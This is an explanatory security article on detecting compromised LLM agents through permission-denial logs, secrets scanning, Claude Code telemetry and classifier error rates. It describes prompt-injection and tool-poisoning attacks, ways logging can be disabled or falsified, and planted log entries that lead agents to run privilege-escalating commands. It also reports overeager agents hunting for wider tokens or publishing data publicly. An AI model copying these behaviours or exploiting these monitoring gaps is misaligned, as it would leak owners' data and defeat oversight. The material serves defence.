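# Permission-denial logs and secrets scanning for detecting compromised LLM integrations

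## What a compromised LLM integration is and what traces it leaves

An LLM integration is a large language model (LLM) connected to tools, data sources or services that it can read from or act on, such as a company's email or customer database. It needs credentials to access those systems, such as passwords or access tokens, which security engineers call secrets. An integration is compromised when its access serves someone other than its owner, or when it acts in ways the owner never approved.

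Two records can help an owner notice a compromised integration. A permission-denial log lists the actions that the model attempted and that a rule, a classifier, a person, a sandbox or the called service refused. The other record is the results of secrets scanning, an automatic search of text for strings that are, or look like, credentials. Whether either record contains anything useful depends on how the compromise happened, and some compromises leave both empty.

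### The tool-call loop

Many integrations are agents: the model works on a task by calling tools repeatedly and chooses each step itself. "Calling" is a slightly misleading word for this. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation from the company that makes the Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a structured request, the tool call, which contains the name of a tool and a set of arguments. Ordinary software around the model, the harness, does the rest:

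1. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools, with a description of each and the arguments it takes.
2. The model answers with a tool call, for instance a request to run a database query.
3. The harness checks the call against its permission rules. If they allow it, the harness runs it, using credentials that the model itself need never see.
4. The harness adds the outcome to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The outcome may be data, an error message or a refusal.
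5. The model continues from there, with more tool calls or a final answer.

Harnesses differ considerably in how they carry out the check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode that allows file reads and edits inside the project and sends shell commands and web requests to a classifier, a model that approves or blocks each one. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and a reason as a tool result, then looks for another way. A single blocked goal can therefore produce several refusals in a row.

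The check also has gaps. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the owner's application usually gets notice of such a call only after it has finished, too late to refuse it. With other tools, the harness can inspect the arguments and the result, but not what the tool's code does in between. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that tools may therefore operate outside the system's monitoring boundary.

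### A support agent and a hostile ticket

Suppose a company uses an LLM agent for customer support. The agent reads incoming tickets, queries the customer database and posts replies through a chat service. Its harness holds an access token for the database and another for the chat service. The database also contains a table of credentials for the company's other software, and an engineer once saved a copy of the chat token there. A ticket arrives about a missing invoice. The ticket also contains instructions, hidden below the complaint in white text on a white background, to read the credentials table and post its contents as a reply to the ticket.

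The scenario follows a real demonstration by General Analysis, which Willison describes in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025). General Analysis showed that a support ticket could get a coding assistant with elevated access to a Supabase database to copy a private table of tokens into the ticket, where the attacker could read it. Supabase, the database company, stated in its reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), that nobody had reported a customer losing data this way.

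Willison calls the underlying danger the "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of sending data out. The support agent has all three and needs them to do its job. In the demonstration, a read-only database connection would have prevented the leak, because the data left through a database write. It would not prevent a leak by the support agent, because the agent's replies leave through the chat service.

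### Injected instructions

In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in content the model reads steer it away from the user's task, as in the ticket example. The attack is possible because the complaint and the planted instructions reach the model in the same stream of text, and models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's, according to the blog of Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. Training has made recent models much harder to mislead. Simon Willison, who follows these attacks closely, acknowledges this in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* but still advises against deploying a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

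The traces the attack leaves depend mostly on the permissions. If the database token covers only the customer tables, the database refuses the query and the harness can log the refusal. If the token covers everything, the query returns rows of credentials, which enter the model's context and then its draft reply. A scanner could find them in either place.

A more careful attacker would instead ask for something like the home addresses of four thousand customers. The agent is allowed to read addresses and post replies, so no permission denial is logged, and a secrets scanner would not flag the addresses because they aren't credentials. The only remaining trace is that a question about one invoice led to a query for four thousand addresses, which is permitted but unusual. Detecting this requires a record of what the agent's queries normally look like.

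The hostile text is itself a trace if the owner keeps a record of what the agent read. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking retrieved documents and tool outputs for commands where only data should be, and for unexpected fields or oversized strings. It argues that owners should treat compromise as an expected part of running such systems. Attacks on language models often produce failures that look wrong only in context, unlike faults in conventional software, which tend to show explicit symptoms.

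### Malicious or altered tools

A tool may be hostile from the start or become hostile with an update. Many integrations get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a program called a server offers tools along with a description of each. The model reads those descriptions before it chooses a tool, so instructions hidden in a description can reach it even when every ticket is harmless. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies this attack, called tool poisoning, and finds weaknesses in the protocol particularly on the client side, meaning in the application that connects to the server.

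Reviewing the tools once is not enough, because a server's list of tools may change over time. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends but does not strictly require that the server notify subscribed clients of such changes. Servers can also label their tools, and a dishonest server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. The specification therefore requires clients to distrust the labels unless they trust the server. The government agencies add that attackers publish tools under names close to those of legitimate ones, and that some tools load new packages of code while they run.

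A poisoned tool description works through the model, so it leaves the same traces as a hostile ticket, which may include a refused query or a credential in a reply. The source is harder to find because an investigator who reads only the tickets will see nothing wrong with them. The records also need to include the tool list as it stood that day.

Hostile code leaves fewer traces. Suppose the support agent uses an outside tool to translate its replies, and an update to that tool makes it copy every reply to a stranger's server. The harness records a call to the translator and the translated text it returns. The owner's two records contain no refusal and no credential, and even the pattern of calls is normal. A log of outgoing network connections might show the copying if the tool runs on the owner's machines, but the owner has no such log if it runs on the supplier's. Willison describes a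 similar trick with software packages, in which a package's documentation includes instructions for the agent to run an ordinary-looking setup step that uploads all the data within reach. The setup command leaves a trace, but it looks like any other setup command.

### Stolen tokens

The token for the chat service is probably a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the technical standard for such tokens, defines a bearer token as one that any party holding it can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Once the attacker has read the chat token in the agent's reply, they can call the chat service from another computer and read customers' conversations without using the agent. These calls bypass the tool-call loop, in which the model proposes calls and the harness checks them, so they leave no entries in the permission-denial log, however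 much the attacker takes.

The traces are in the service's logs. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques. Its entry *Application Access Token* describes the use of stolen tokens in place of login credentials. For services such as Slack and GitHub, MITRE's *Detection Strategy for T1528* recommends looking for access from new network addresses or unknown applications, and for unusual volumes of data. An owner needs the service's logs to run these checks, and must otherwise rely on the supplier.

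An attacker with the agent's token acts under the agent's identity. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners point out that such misuse produces audit entries that look legitimate, which delays detection. The owner's best chance of detection often comes earlier, when the token first appears in a reply, a log file or a code repository where a scanner could find it. If the attacker copied the token from an engineer's laptop, it may never appear in any of those places.

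### Overstepping without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its task when nobody prompts it to. Anthropic gives several reasons besides injection. The agent may be overeager and take steps the user would not approve to finish the job, it may misjudge how far an action's effects reach, or the model may pursue an aim of its own. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent met an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Similarly, if a customer asked the support agent for a refund and the database refused access to the billing table, the agent might look for a token with wider rights.

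This kind of overstepping often leaves permission denials, since an overeager agent is likely to reach the limits of its permissions and has no reason to hide it. It may also leave credentials in text if the agent prints a configuration file into its context. When the permissions are too broad, it leaves neither trace. For example, the harness would permit the call if an agent deleted the wrong customer's records while trying to help. The hardest case to detect would be a model that had its own aim and concealed it, since it could limit itself to actions that would not be denied or flagged.

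An overeager agent is compromised only in a loose sense, since there is no intruder, but it can leave much the same log entry as an attack. A refused query on the credentials table, for example, could come from a hostile ticket, a poisoned tool description or an agent overstepping to finish its task. Anthropic argues that blocking the action is the defence whatever the cause, but the owner's next steps depend more on it. After an injection, the owner needs to find its source and perhaps replace tokens, whereas clearer instructions or narrower permissions may be enough after an honest mistake.

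### Detecting and preventing

Detection lets the owner know about a hostile action, and prevention stops it from taking effect. A permission denial involves both, because the refusal keeps the query from running and the log entry shows that something attempted it. Logging alone, however thorough, would only record the loss, whereas the refusal protects the table even if nobody reads the log.

Whether secrets scanning can prevent a leak depends on when the scan runs. A scanner that examines the agent's reply before the harness posts it can act as an inline block, a check that runs before an action takes effect and can stop it. If the same scanner runs over the chat history ten minutes later, it can only raise an alert, and by then the attacker may have copied the token. The alert still lets the owner revoke the token, but it cannot undo the exposure of anything the attacker has already read.

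### Measuring a detector

Suppose the support agent makes 10,000 tool calls in a month, 20 of which serve an attacker. A detector flags 65 calls, of which 15 are hostile and 50 are harmless. On the day of the attack, the first hostile query runs at 09:00 and the agent posts the chat token at 09:01. An engineer recognises the compromise at 15:00 and revokes the token at 17:01.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
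|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of harmful events that the detector flags | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless events that the detector flags | 50 of 9,980, or 0.5% |
| Precision | Share of the detector's alerts that are real | 15 of 65, or 23% |
| Detection window | Time from the first hostile action until someone recognises the compromise | 6 hours |
| Exposure window | Time from a credential's leak until its revocation | 8 hours |

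Even with a false positive rate of only 0.5%, more than three in four alerts are false, because harmless calls outnumber hostile ones by 499 to 1. If *p* is the share of calls that are hostile, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then precision = *Rp* / (*Rp* + *F*(1 − *p*)). If the month had 2 hostile calls instead of 20, the same detector's precision would fall to about 3%.

One of the two windows can be long while the other is short. A token that sat in a public code repository for a month before anyone misused it has a long exposure window, even if the owner recognises the misuse within minutes. A system that revokes leaked tokens automatically can close the exposure window while the hostile instructions are still active in the ticket queue.

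Recall is the hardest of these figures to obtain because it requires counting the attacks that the detector missed. Owners can estimate it by staging their own attacks. Recall also depends on which events are counted. The 75% above covers only calls that passed through the harness, so an attacker who used the stolen chat token from another computer could make thousands more calls without changing it.

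## Recording the actions a model was refused

When the support agent tries to read the credentials table, any of seven checks may stop it: a rule in the harness, a script the owner added, a classifier, a person, the operating system, the server that provides the tool, or the database itself. These checks work with different information, so the same attempt can leave a detailed record at one and nothing at the others. An owner who logs only the harness's refusals will miss every attempt the harness allowed and a later check stopped.

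### Where a refusal can arise

A permission rule in the harness is usually the first check on an action. The harness has the tool's name, the full arguments and the session history, so it can log a refusal with most of its context. But a rule matches text, and the text of a command does not always determine what the command will do. In *Mind the Gap*, Holmwood (2026) had Claude Code on Windows run a command with a placeholder for the computer's name. The network traffic and the agent's log contained the placeholder. Only the operating system's record contained the real name, because the shell substituted it after the harness passed the command on. Similarly, a rule that searches commands for a forbidden file name could miss one hidden in a variable.

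Many harnesses also run hooks, which are scripts the owner writes to run at fixed points, such as just before a tool call. Unlike a fixed rule, a hook can look up facts. The support agent's hook could check whether the customer number in a query belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket. That check would block the query for four thousand addresses, which a rule allowing reads of the address table would permit.

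A classifier, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, judges whether an action fits the task, so it can refuse calls that no rule covers. It sometimes blocks acceptable actions and allows ones it should block. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, auto mode can also deny a call when the classifier has returned no verdict. The log should record these denials separately, since a missing verdict suggests a technical fault and is little evidence of how the agent is behaving.

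When a person really did refuse a call, the refusal is good evidence, because they know what they asked for and that may not be written down anywhere else. However, people dismiss prompts without reading them, and some refusals that appear to come from a person do not. For example, in November 2026 Anthropic added a setting to Claude Code that denies any call that would otherwise wait for someone to answer a prompt (Anthropic, 2026).

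An operating-system sandbox limits the files and network addresses that a process can reach. It checks the actual file or address, after the shell has filled in variables and started any other programs, so an attacker cannot get around it by disguising the command. But the sandbox has no access to the conversation, so its log may contain a process number and a file path with nothing to connect them to a tool call.

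An MCP server can refuse a call under its own access rules, and so can a gateway, which is a proxy that some organisations place between their agents and many MCP servers. If a poisoned tool description leads thirty employees' agents to attempt the same forbidden call, the gateway logs all thirty refusals in one place, while each agent's harness logs only its own. A server's own report of its actions is weaker evidence. Holmwood built a decoy MCP server whose only tool did nothing and reported success, and Claude Code logged the call as successful.

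The last check is the receiving service's access control. On Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, the CloudTrail log records a refused request with an error code such as AccessDenied, the operation, the identity that made the request and the network address it came from. This is the only one of the seven places that would record an attacker using a stolen token from another computer. The entry contains nothing about the ticket or the prompt. CloudTrail also omits reads of individual stored files unless the owner turns on what AWS calls data events, so a refused attempt to read a file may be missing.

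The sandbox, the tool's server or the cloud service can refuse a call after the harness has allowed it. The harness's log then shows a permitted action that ended in an error. A search for rejected calls will not find these refusals, so the owner also has to search the error messages of failed calls for phrases such as "permission denied".

### What to put in the record

Suppose the database refuses the support agent's query because the agent's account has no right to read the credentials table. A useful record would look like this:

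| Field | Value in the example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 09:00:12 UTC | Lining the event up with other logs |
| Session and call ID | Session 7f3a, call 12 | Finding the result of the same call |
| Identity | support-agent, using database account support_reader | Knowing whose access to restrict |
| Tool | query_database | Knowing which tool made the attempt |
| Arguments | SELECT * FROM integration_tokens | Judging what the call was meant to do |
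| Target | Table integration_tokens in the customer database | Searching for other attempts on the same data |
| Decision | Refused | Separating refusals from allowed calls |
| Decided by | Database: support_reader may not read this table | Knowing which check worked |
| Outcome | Error, no rows returned | Confirming that the refusal took effect |
| Preceding content | Ticket 48213, read at 09:00:07 | Finding the hidden instructions |

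General security guidance covers most of these fields. SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, includes a control (AU-3) that requires audit records to include the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and the identities involved. The Logging Cheat Sheet from OWASP, a non-profit for software security, recommends logging access-control failures and keeping passwords, access tokens and encryption keys out of the log. Both address software in general, and ordinary programs do not follow instructions in the documents they process, so neither list includes what the program had just read.

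For an LLM integration, that field is often the quickest way to find the cause. The harness can fill it with a list of the documents and tool results that entered the context since the user's last request, including a copy or fingerprint of each because an attacker may edit the original afterwards. The list shows what could have prompted the call, though it narrows the search less if the agent had read forty tickets instead of one.

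### Claude Code as a worked case

Claude Code can export its activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs and measurements to a collector that the owner runs. The export is off until someone configures it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness emits a `tool_decision` event when it accepts or rejects a call, and a `tool_result` event when a tool finishes. A rejected call never produces a `tool_result`, so a dashboard built only on those events would show no rejected calls. A team might well build one that way, since `tool_result` events include durations and error details.

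By default, the event for a rejected call contains the tool's name but not its arguments. If the tool comes from an MCP server that the user configured, the event contains only the text "mcp_tool" instead of the name. If the support agent ran on Claude Code with this setup, a rejected query on the credentials table would look identical to a rejected request to translate a reply.

Setting the variable `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` to 1 adds detail, although less for rejected calls than for completed ones. For a rejected shell command, the log then includes the full command. Older versions omitted it even with the flag on, and *Compare Versions* lists the release that added it. For a rejected MCP tool call, the only documented fields are the names of the server and the tool. The arguments are in `tool_input`, which belongs to `tool_result` and therefore never appears when Claude Code rejects the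 call. File paths are also missing from rejections, so the log may show that Claude Code refused to let the model read a file without showing whether that file held the company's passwords.

The `source` field, which records where the decision came from, is easy to misread. The value "config" covers project settings, personal rules, company policy, command-line flags and the current permission mode, without indicating which one applied. Claude Code also reports "config" when the permission prompt fails, for example because the program answering it returned an invalid result. An engineer cannot tell from the event whether the rule protecting the credentials blocked the agent or the approval program crashed. In an interactive session, "user_reject" means that a person chose "No". In an unattended session, it can also mean that the call matched a deny rule in someone's personal settings.

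The `PermissionDenied` hook resolves part of this ambiguity. Claude Code runs it when auto mode denies a tool call, so the owner can log those denials separately from others. The owner can also limit the hook to specific tools by name. The hook can return a `retry` value to let the model know that it may try the call again, but Claude Code ignores this value if the classifier gave no verdict. A script used only for logging should omit `retry` so that it doesn't encourage the agent to repeat the denied call.

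This hook does not cover refusals by a deny rule or a person. To record the arguments of those calls, the owner can use `PreToolUse`, a hook that runs before a tool call and receives its full input. Two other hooks run after a call, one if it succeeds and one if it fails. If the log has a `PreToolUse` entry for a call but no entry from either later hook, the call was refused or the user interrupted it. Claude Code gives each call an identifier that appears in both the telemetry and these hooks, so the owner can join the records.

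When a developer signs in with a Claude account, each Claude Code event includes that person's email address. When Claude Code uses a plain API key or runs through another company's cloud, the events include only installation and session identifiers, so the administrator has to add the person's name. Claude Code does not analyse these events, and Anthropic leaves baselines, correlation and alerts to the owner's monitoring system.

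### Denials that stopped nothing

Patchwork is a tool that adds policy rules and an audit log to coding agents through their hooks. For about two months in 2026, it logged denials of actions that then went ahead. Its *Security Advisory* traces the fault to the format of its hook's reply to Claude Code. The hook returned a field called `allow` set to false, but Claude Code expects a nested field called `permissionDecision` set to "deny" and ignores fields it does not recognise. It therefore treated each denial as if the hook had returned no decision, and proceeded.

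The fault affected every denial that Patchwork issued before a tool call, including those for SSH keys, credential files and destructive commands. A safeguard that was supposed to deny the action if Patchwork's own code crashed used the same wrong format. The developers had tested the policy logic and the hook's output, but had no test that ran Claude Code and checked whether the action stopped.

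They noticed the problem on 16 April during a routine review of the log. One tool call had an entry marked "denied" at 19:55:42 and another marked "completed" at 19:55:43. They fixed the format the same day and tried six forbidden actions, including reading an AWS credentials file and force-pushing to a code repository. Claude Code now blocked all six.

An automatic check can raise an alert whenever the same call has both a denial and a completion, as the Patchwork advisory also recommends. Claude Code's telemetry allows a second check because it counts the hooks that returned a blocking decision. If a policy tool logs a denial but Claude Code's count for that call is zero, the denial probably had no effect.

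Neither comparison helps if the events are missing, so the owner also needs a test denial whose correct outcome is known in advance. A harmless action is best, since a failed test then does no damage:

1. Add a rule that forbids the agent to create a file called denial-test.txt.
2. Ask the agent to create a different, permitted file, and check that it exists. This confirms that the agent and its tools are working.
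3. Ask the agent to create denial-test.txt.
4. Check that the file does not exist, that the central log contains a denial with the right tool, call ID and decider, and that there is no completion for the same call.

If the file exists, the block failed. If there is neither a file nor a log entry, either the logging failed or the model never made the call, and the session transcript will show which. The owner should repeat the test for each point of refusal and each way of running the agent, and again after updates.

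It also helps to crash a check on purpose and see whether the action is still blocked. Developers who build agents on Claude Code's software kit can supply a callback, a function that the harness calls to check an action before it runs. If the callback failed, the action could still go ahead. In November 2026 Anthropic added an option that blocks the action when the callback fails, but developers have to select it.

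### Events that never arrive

Some logging faults appear only in certain run modes. In version 2.1.42 of Claude Code, a user found that unattended sessions started by a script emitted no `tool_decision` events, although interactive sessions did. Rejected calls produce no `tool_result` event either, so a refusal in such a session would have produced neither event. The gap seems to have closed since, because Holmwood's unattended runs in August 2026, on versions 2.1.222 to 2.1.228, did produce `tool_decision` events. Those runs contained only accepted calls, so they don't show whether unattended sessions now log rejections, and an owner should run the test denial in that mode.

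Claude Code also silently discarded log events, including `tool_decision`, that occurred before its telemetry had finished starting. Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.161* (2026) describes the release that fixed this. Other agents have had similar gaps. A thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, *Hooks afterAgentResponse / afterAgentThought not firing in headless CLI*, reports that two hooks did not run in unattended sessions. These hooks record the model's replies and reasoning, which an investigator would want when looking into a refusal.

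Updates can also remove fields that a monitoring system depends on. In March 2026 Anthropic changed `tool_result` to include tool parameters only when the detail flag is set. An owner who had been searching those parameters without the flag would have kept receiving events after the upgrade, but without the parameters.

The repository that the agent works on can also turn the log off, because Claude Code reads some of its settings from files there. Claude Code ignores repository settings that would send telemetry to a different address, but it applies one that sets the log exporter to "none". A developer who opens a hostile repository could therefore lose the log for the session in which hostile instructions are most likely. Anthropic's remedy is to set the exporter in the managed settings, which the company's administrator controls and a repository cannot override. Setting only the collector's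 address there is not enough, because a developer or a repository can still switch the exporter off.

The collector receives no events if the exporter breaks or if nobody uses Claude Code, so the security team needs an alert for when events stop arriving. Claude Code sends a count of started sessions separately from its log events, and a machine that sends session counts but no events probably has a fault. If a repository's settings turn off both, the model provider's usage records should still show that somebody used the model.

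### Logs that an attacker can alter

An agent may be able to use shell commands to access a log kept on its own machine. Patchwork therefore has a rule against reading its audit log, which was one of the six rules its developers tested. Sending the events to another system is safer. Anthropic documents a default interval of five seconds between log exports, so an intruder has little time to delete an entry before it leaves the machine. The agent's credential for sending events should let it add entries but not change or delete them.

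Fast export does not help if the entries are false when the harness writes them. Holmwood showed how this could happen by altering the Claude Code program on disk, assuming an attacker with full control of the computer. In one test, the altered program logged a decoy file name while the command used the real one. The network traffic still contained the name the model had requested, so comparing it with the log exposed the change. In another test, Holmwood altered the code that builds the command. The log and the network traffic then contained the same wrong file name, and only the operating system's record showed which file the command had touched.

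That record comes from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Windows (ETW), macOS (ESF) and Linux (eBPF) each have a facility for it, and security products already use these facilities to record which programs start and with what arguments. The kernel's record can show whether a refused shell command started anyway, so it would have revealed Patchwork's fault for commands such as a forced push. To detect a forbidden file read, the owner would also have to record file access, which produces far more data.

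Even a record of program starts is large. Holmwood recorded about 900 events in a session with a single tool call, and none of them contained the call's identifier. Holmwood matched events to calls by putting a unique marker in each command. In normal use, an analyst has to match them by time and by which program started which.

Unmatched events can also be harmless. In one run, 27 program starts had no counterpart in the harness's log or the network traffic. One was the Windows calculator, which opened after Holmwood asked the agent to save a sentence containing "; calc". The agent didn't put the sentence in quotation marks, so the shell ran "calc" as a command. The other 26 were programs Claude Code had started for its own purposes, such as git commands. An owner would need to learn which programs the harness normally starts before treating an unexplained one as a sign of compromise.

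Kernel recording may also fail against the attacker Holmwood assumed, who has full control of the computer and might be able to interfere with its security software. Verifying the program's digital signature before it runs takes less work and defends against an altered copy, provided the attacker can't control the check.

### Secrets and hostile text in the log

Detail logging creates another place where credentials can leak. Developers and agents often put tokens directly into shell commands, and Claude Code exports the full command. Anthropic advises turning on detail logging only if the collector is approved to hold such content, and filtering sensitive values at the collector.

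The filter should run before anything reaches storage and use the same credential patterns as a secrets scanner. It can replace each credential with a fingerprint computed using a secret key. Investigators can then see when the same token appears in several commands, but someone who steals the log does not get the token. Filters that work by field name are easy to get wrong. If the owner turns on prompt logging, Claude Code writes each prompt to two fields, `prompt` and `prompt_text`, so a filter that covers only one leaves the text readable in the other.

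A log of refusals also preserves text that an attacker may have written, because it records the wording of injected commands that were refused. This is dangerous if the owner has a language model read the log to sort alerts or fix faults. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested a similar risk with AWS logs. One planted entry looked like an ordinary permission denial. It reported that a service could not assume a role, cited an invented procedure (SOP-2847), and gave a command that would attach a powerful access policy to the company's production role.

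Shah wrote 32 such attacks and ten harmless entries, and gave them to eight models acting as debugging agents. Each model received each attack five times under each set of instructions, for 160 trials per set. The test harness intercepted the commands, so none ran. When the instructions allowed the agent to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B reproduced the planted command word for word as its first dangerous action in 86% of trials. GPT-4o did so in 53%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. These models are older than the current ones, so the rates are a poor guide to what an owner would see today.

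The results for filters may hold up better, because they depend on how the attack is presented. Microsoft's Prompt Shield detected one of the 32 attacks and Google's Model Armor detected none, although both recognised the same payloads once Shah removed the surrounding log text. Amazon's filter did not inspect tool results. Among the models, recognising an attack was not enough to prevent dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the injection in 115 of its 160 trials and never copied a planted command, but in 31 trials it still attempted a dangerous command that it had come up with itself.

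Telling the agents only to investigate and not to carry out fixes helped a great deal. Llama still copied the planted command in 30% of trials, but no other model exceeded 2%. Shah recommends enforcing the same limit through permissions, by giving a debugging agent tools that can read logs but not change the infrastructure. If the agent must make changes, a person should approve each one, and a separate policy check should block changes to access rights even if a log entry appears to authorise them. A model that sorts refusals usually needs only read access to the redacted log, and an engineer can make any changes to the agent's permissions.

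## Deciding which refusals deserve an alert

Most refusals that reach the central log should not interrupt an engineer. Attacks are rare, while agents constantly run into permission rules during ordinary work, and an engineer who receives hundreds of harmless alerts will stop reading them.

A correct refusal can still be a false alarm. If the support agent tries to delete an old customer record to tidy up, the harness is right to stop it, but nobody has attacked the agent. An engineer looking for a compromise has to count that refusal as a false positive, even though published error rates for permission checks count it as a success.

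### Where harmless refusals come from

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, counted the refusals agents run into when nobody is attacking them. They gave twelve coding agents 89 programming tasks in a locked-down environment, with a fixed list of permitted internet domains, a mostly read-only file system and no administrator rights. About a third of the runs with complete logs (675 of 2,051) contained at least one refused action. A company whose rules suit its work should see fewer, because the researchers deliberately left domains that some tasks needed off the permitted list and did not tell the agents about the restrictions.

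Runs that hit the network block recorded an average of 10.5 network refusals each. The researchers attributed 62% of all network refusals to repeat attempts at a destination that the same run had already failed to reach. They could not tell from the log whether the model had initiated a retry or a package installer had retried automatically, as installers do by default. Five of the tasks produced just over half of the refusals.

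Misconfigured rules are another common source of refusals. By default, Claude Code's auto mode trusts only the working directory and the code repository's own remote addresses, so it refuses uploads to the company's own cloud storage until someone lists that storage as trusted. According to Anthropic, repeated denials for the same destination usually mean that the classifier lacks this kind of context. These refusals should go to whoever maintains the configuration, who can add the missing entry. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, which documents a similar feature of the coding agent Codex, recommends adjusting the sandbox's limits first if too many mundane actions need review.

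Overeager agents produce the refusals that look most like attacks. In one case at Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked both. An engineer who saw only the refused calls could reasonably suspect data theft in the first case and an intruder seeking wider access in the second.

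### Anthropic's measurements of auto mode

Auto mode has the most detailed published figures of any such classifier, but most come from Anthropic's tests of its own product, for which it chose the test cases and comparisons.

In the first results, published in March 2026, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. These rates are for two stages combined, a fast check that leans towards blocking and a slower one that reasons about whatever the first flags. The first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions, so adding the second stage removed most of the false blocks but more than doubled the missed overeager actions.

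The 0.4% rate is a sound estimate for Anthropic's own engineers, since it comes from their ordinary work. Another company may see a higher rate, particularly before it has listed its trusted systems. The 17% rate is much less certain because it rests on about nine missed actions out of 52 (95% confidence interval roughly 9% to 30%). Anthropic collected those 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it, so the sample excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may do worse on those. Many of the synthetic attempts were disguised, but none came from an attacker who had studied this classifier and adjusted to it.

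In August 2026 Anthropic compared the classifier with people and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

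The study is good evidence that people who approve a long series of prompts stop reading them, but weaker evidence about how carefully engineers protect their own production systems, because the testers had nothing of their own at risk. The comparison also doesn't include a false positive rate. A reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%, so an owner can't work out from the 89% how many harmless actions the classifier would block.

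Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate is consistent with inattention, but most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would also approve. The figure does not measure how many of the approved commands should have been refused.

Another comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, and some choose manual review for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode whenever a session touches production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual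 sessions would contain more serious harm even if both methods of review worked equally well.

The most useful figure for planning alerts is Gusto's finding of an auto mode denial in roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May. At a company like Gusto, alerting on every denial would mean an engineer reviewing about one session in ten. Anthropic presents the figure as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the published account does not include how many of the denials were justified.

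### Independent tests

Outside researchers got much worse results on tasks with deliberately vague instructions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests for jobs such as restarting services and cleaning up old files, without fully specifying what it was allowed to act on. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Part of the reason was that the classifier never checks file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

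*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 128 tasks in November on newer versions of three products. The table gives the share of actions each product's checker refused.

| Product | Unauthorised actions refused | Authorised actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11 of 24 (46%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 6 of 84 (7%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
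| Qwen Code | 7 of 35 (20%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the differences between the two columns was statistically significant, so an observer of these tasks could infer almost nothing from a refusal about whether the agent had overstepped. Claude Code also refused some authorised job cancellations and branch deletions, so a refusal can block clean-up that the owner wanted.

This is mostly because the requests were vague. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, such as a rule that users may delete only their own files. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request defining its scope and had the checkers judge the same actions again. Claude Code's refusals of unauthorised actions rose from 33% to 92%, and its refusals of authorised ones fell from 42% to 2%. (The starting figures differ from those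 in the table because the checker's decisions vary between runs.) The added sentences were derived from the benchmark's answers, so an owner's own wording would probably help less. Still, writing down what a task covers looks like an easy way to make refusals more informative. For the support agent, the sentence might be "Read only the records of the customer who wrote the ticket."

### How rare attacks swamp an alert

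Even a 0.4% false positive rate can affect many sessions, because each session contains many calls. If each harmless call has a probability *f* of refusal and the refusals are independent, the chance of at least one refusal in *n* calls is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For 100 checked calls at 0.4%, that is 1 − 0.996^100, or 33%.

Real refusals tend to cluster, since one badly configured destination can cause ten in a row. They therefore affect fewer sessions than the formula predicts, because it assumes refusals are independent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports the same pattern for a detector meant to flag 5% of harmless calls. If the flags had been independent, 69% of runs would have had at least one, but only 59% did. The 33% is therefore probably too high for a company with the same rate per call.

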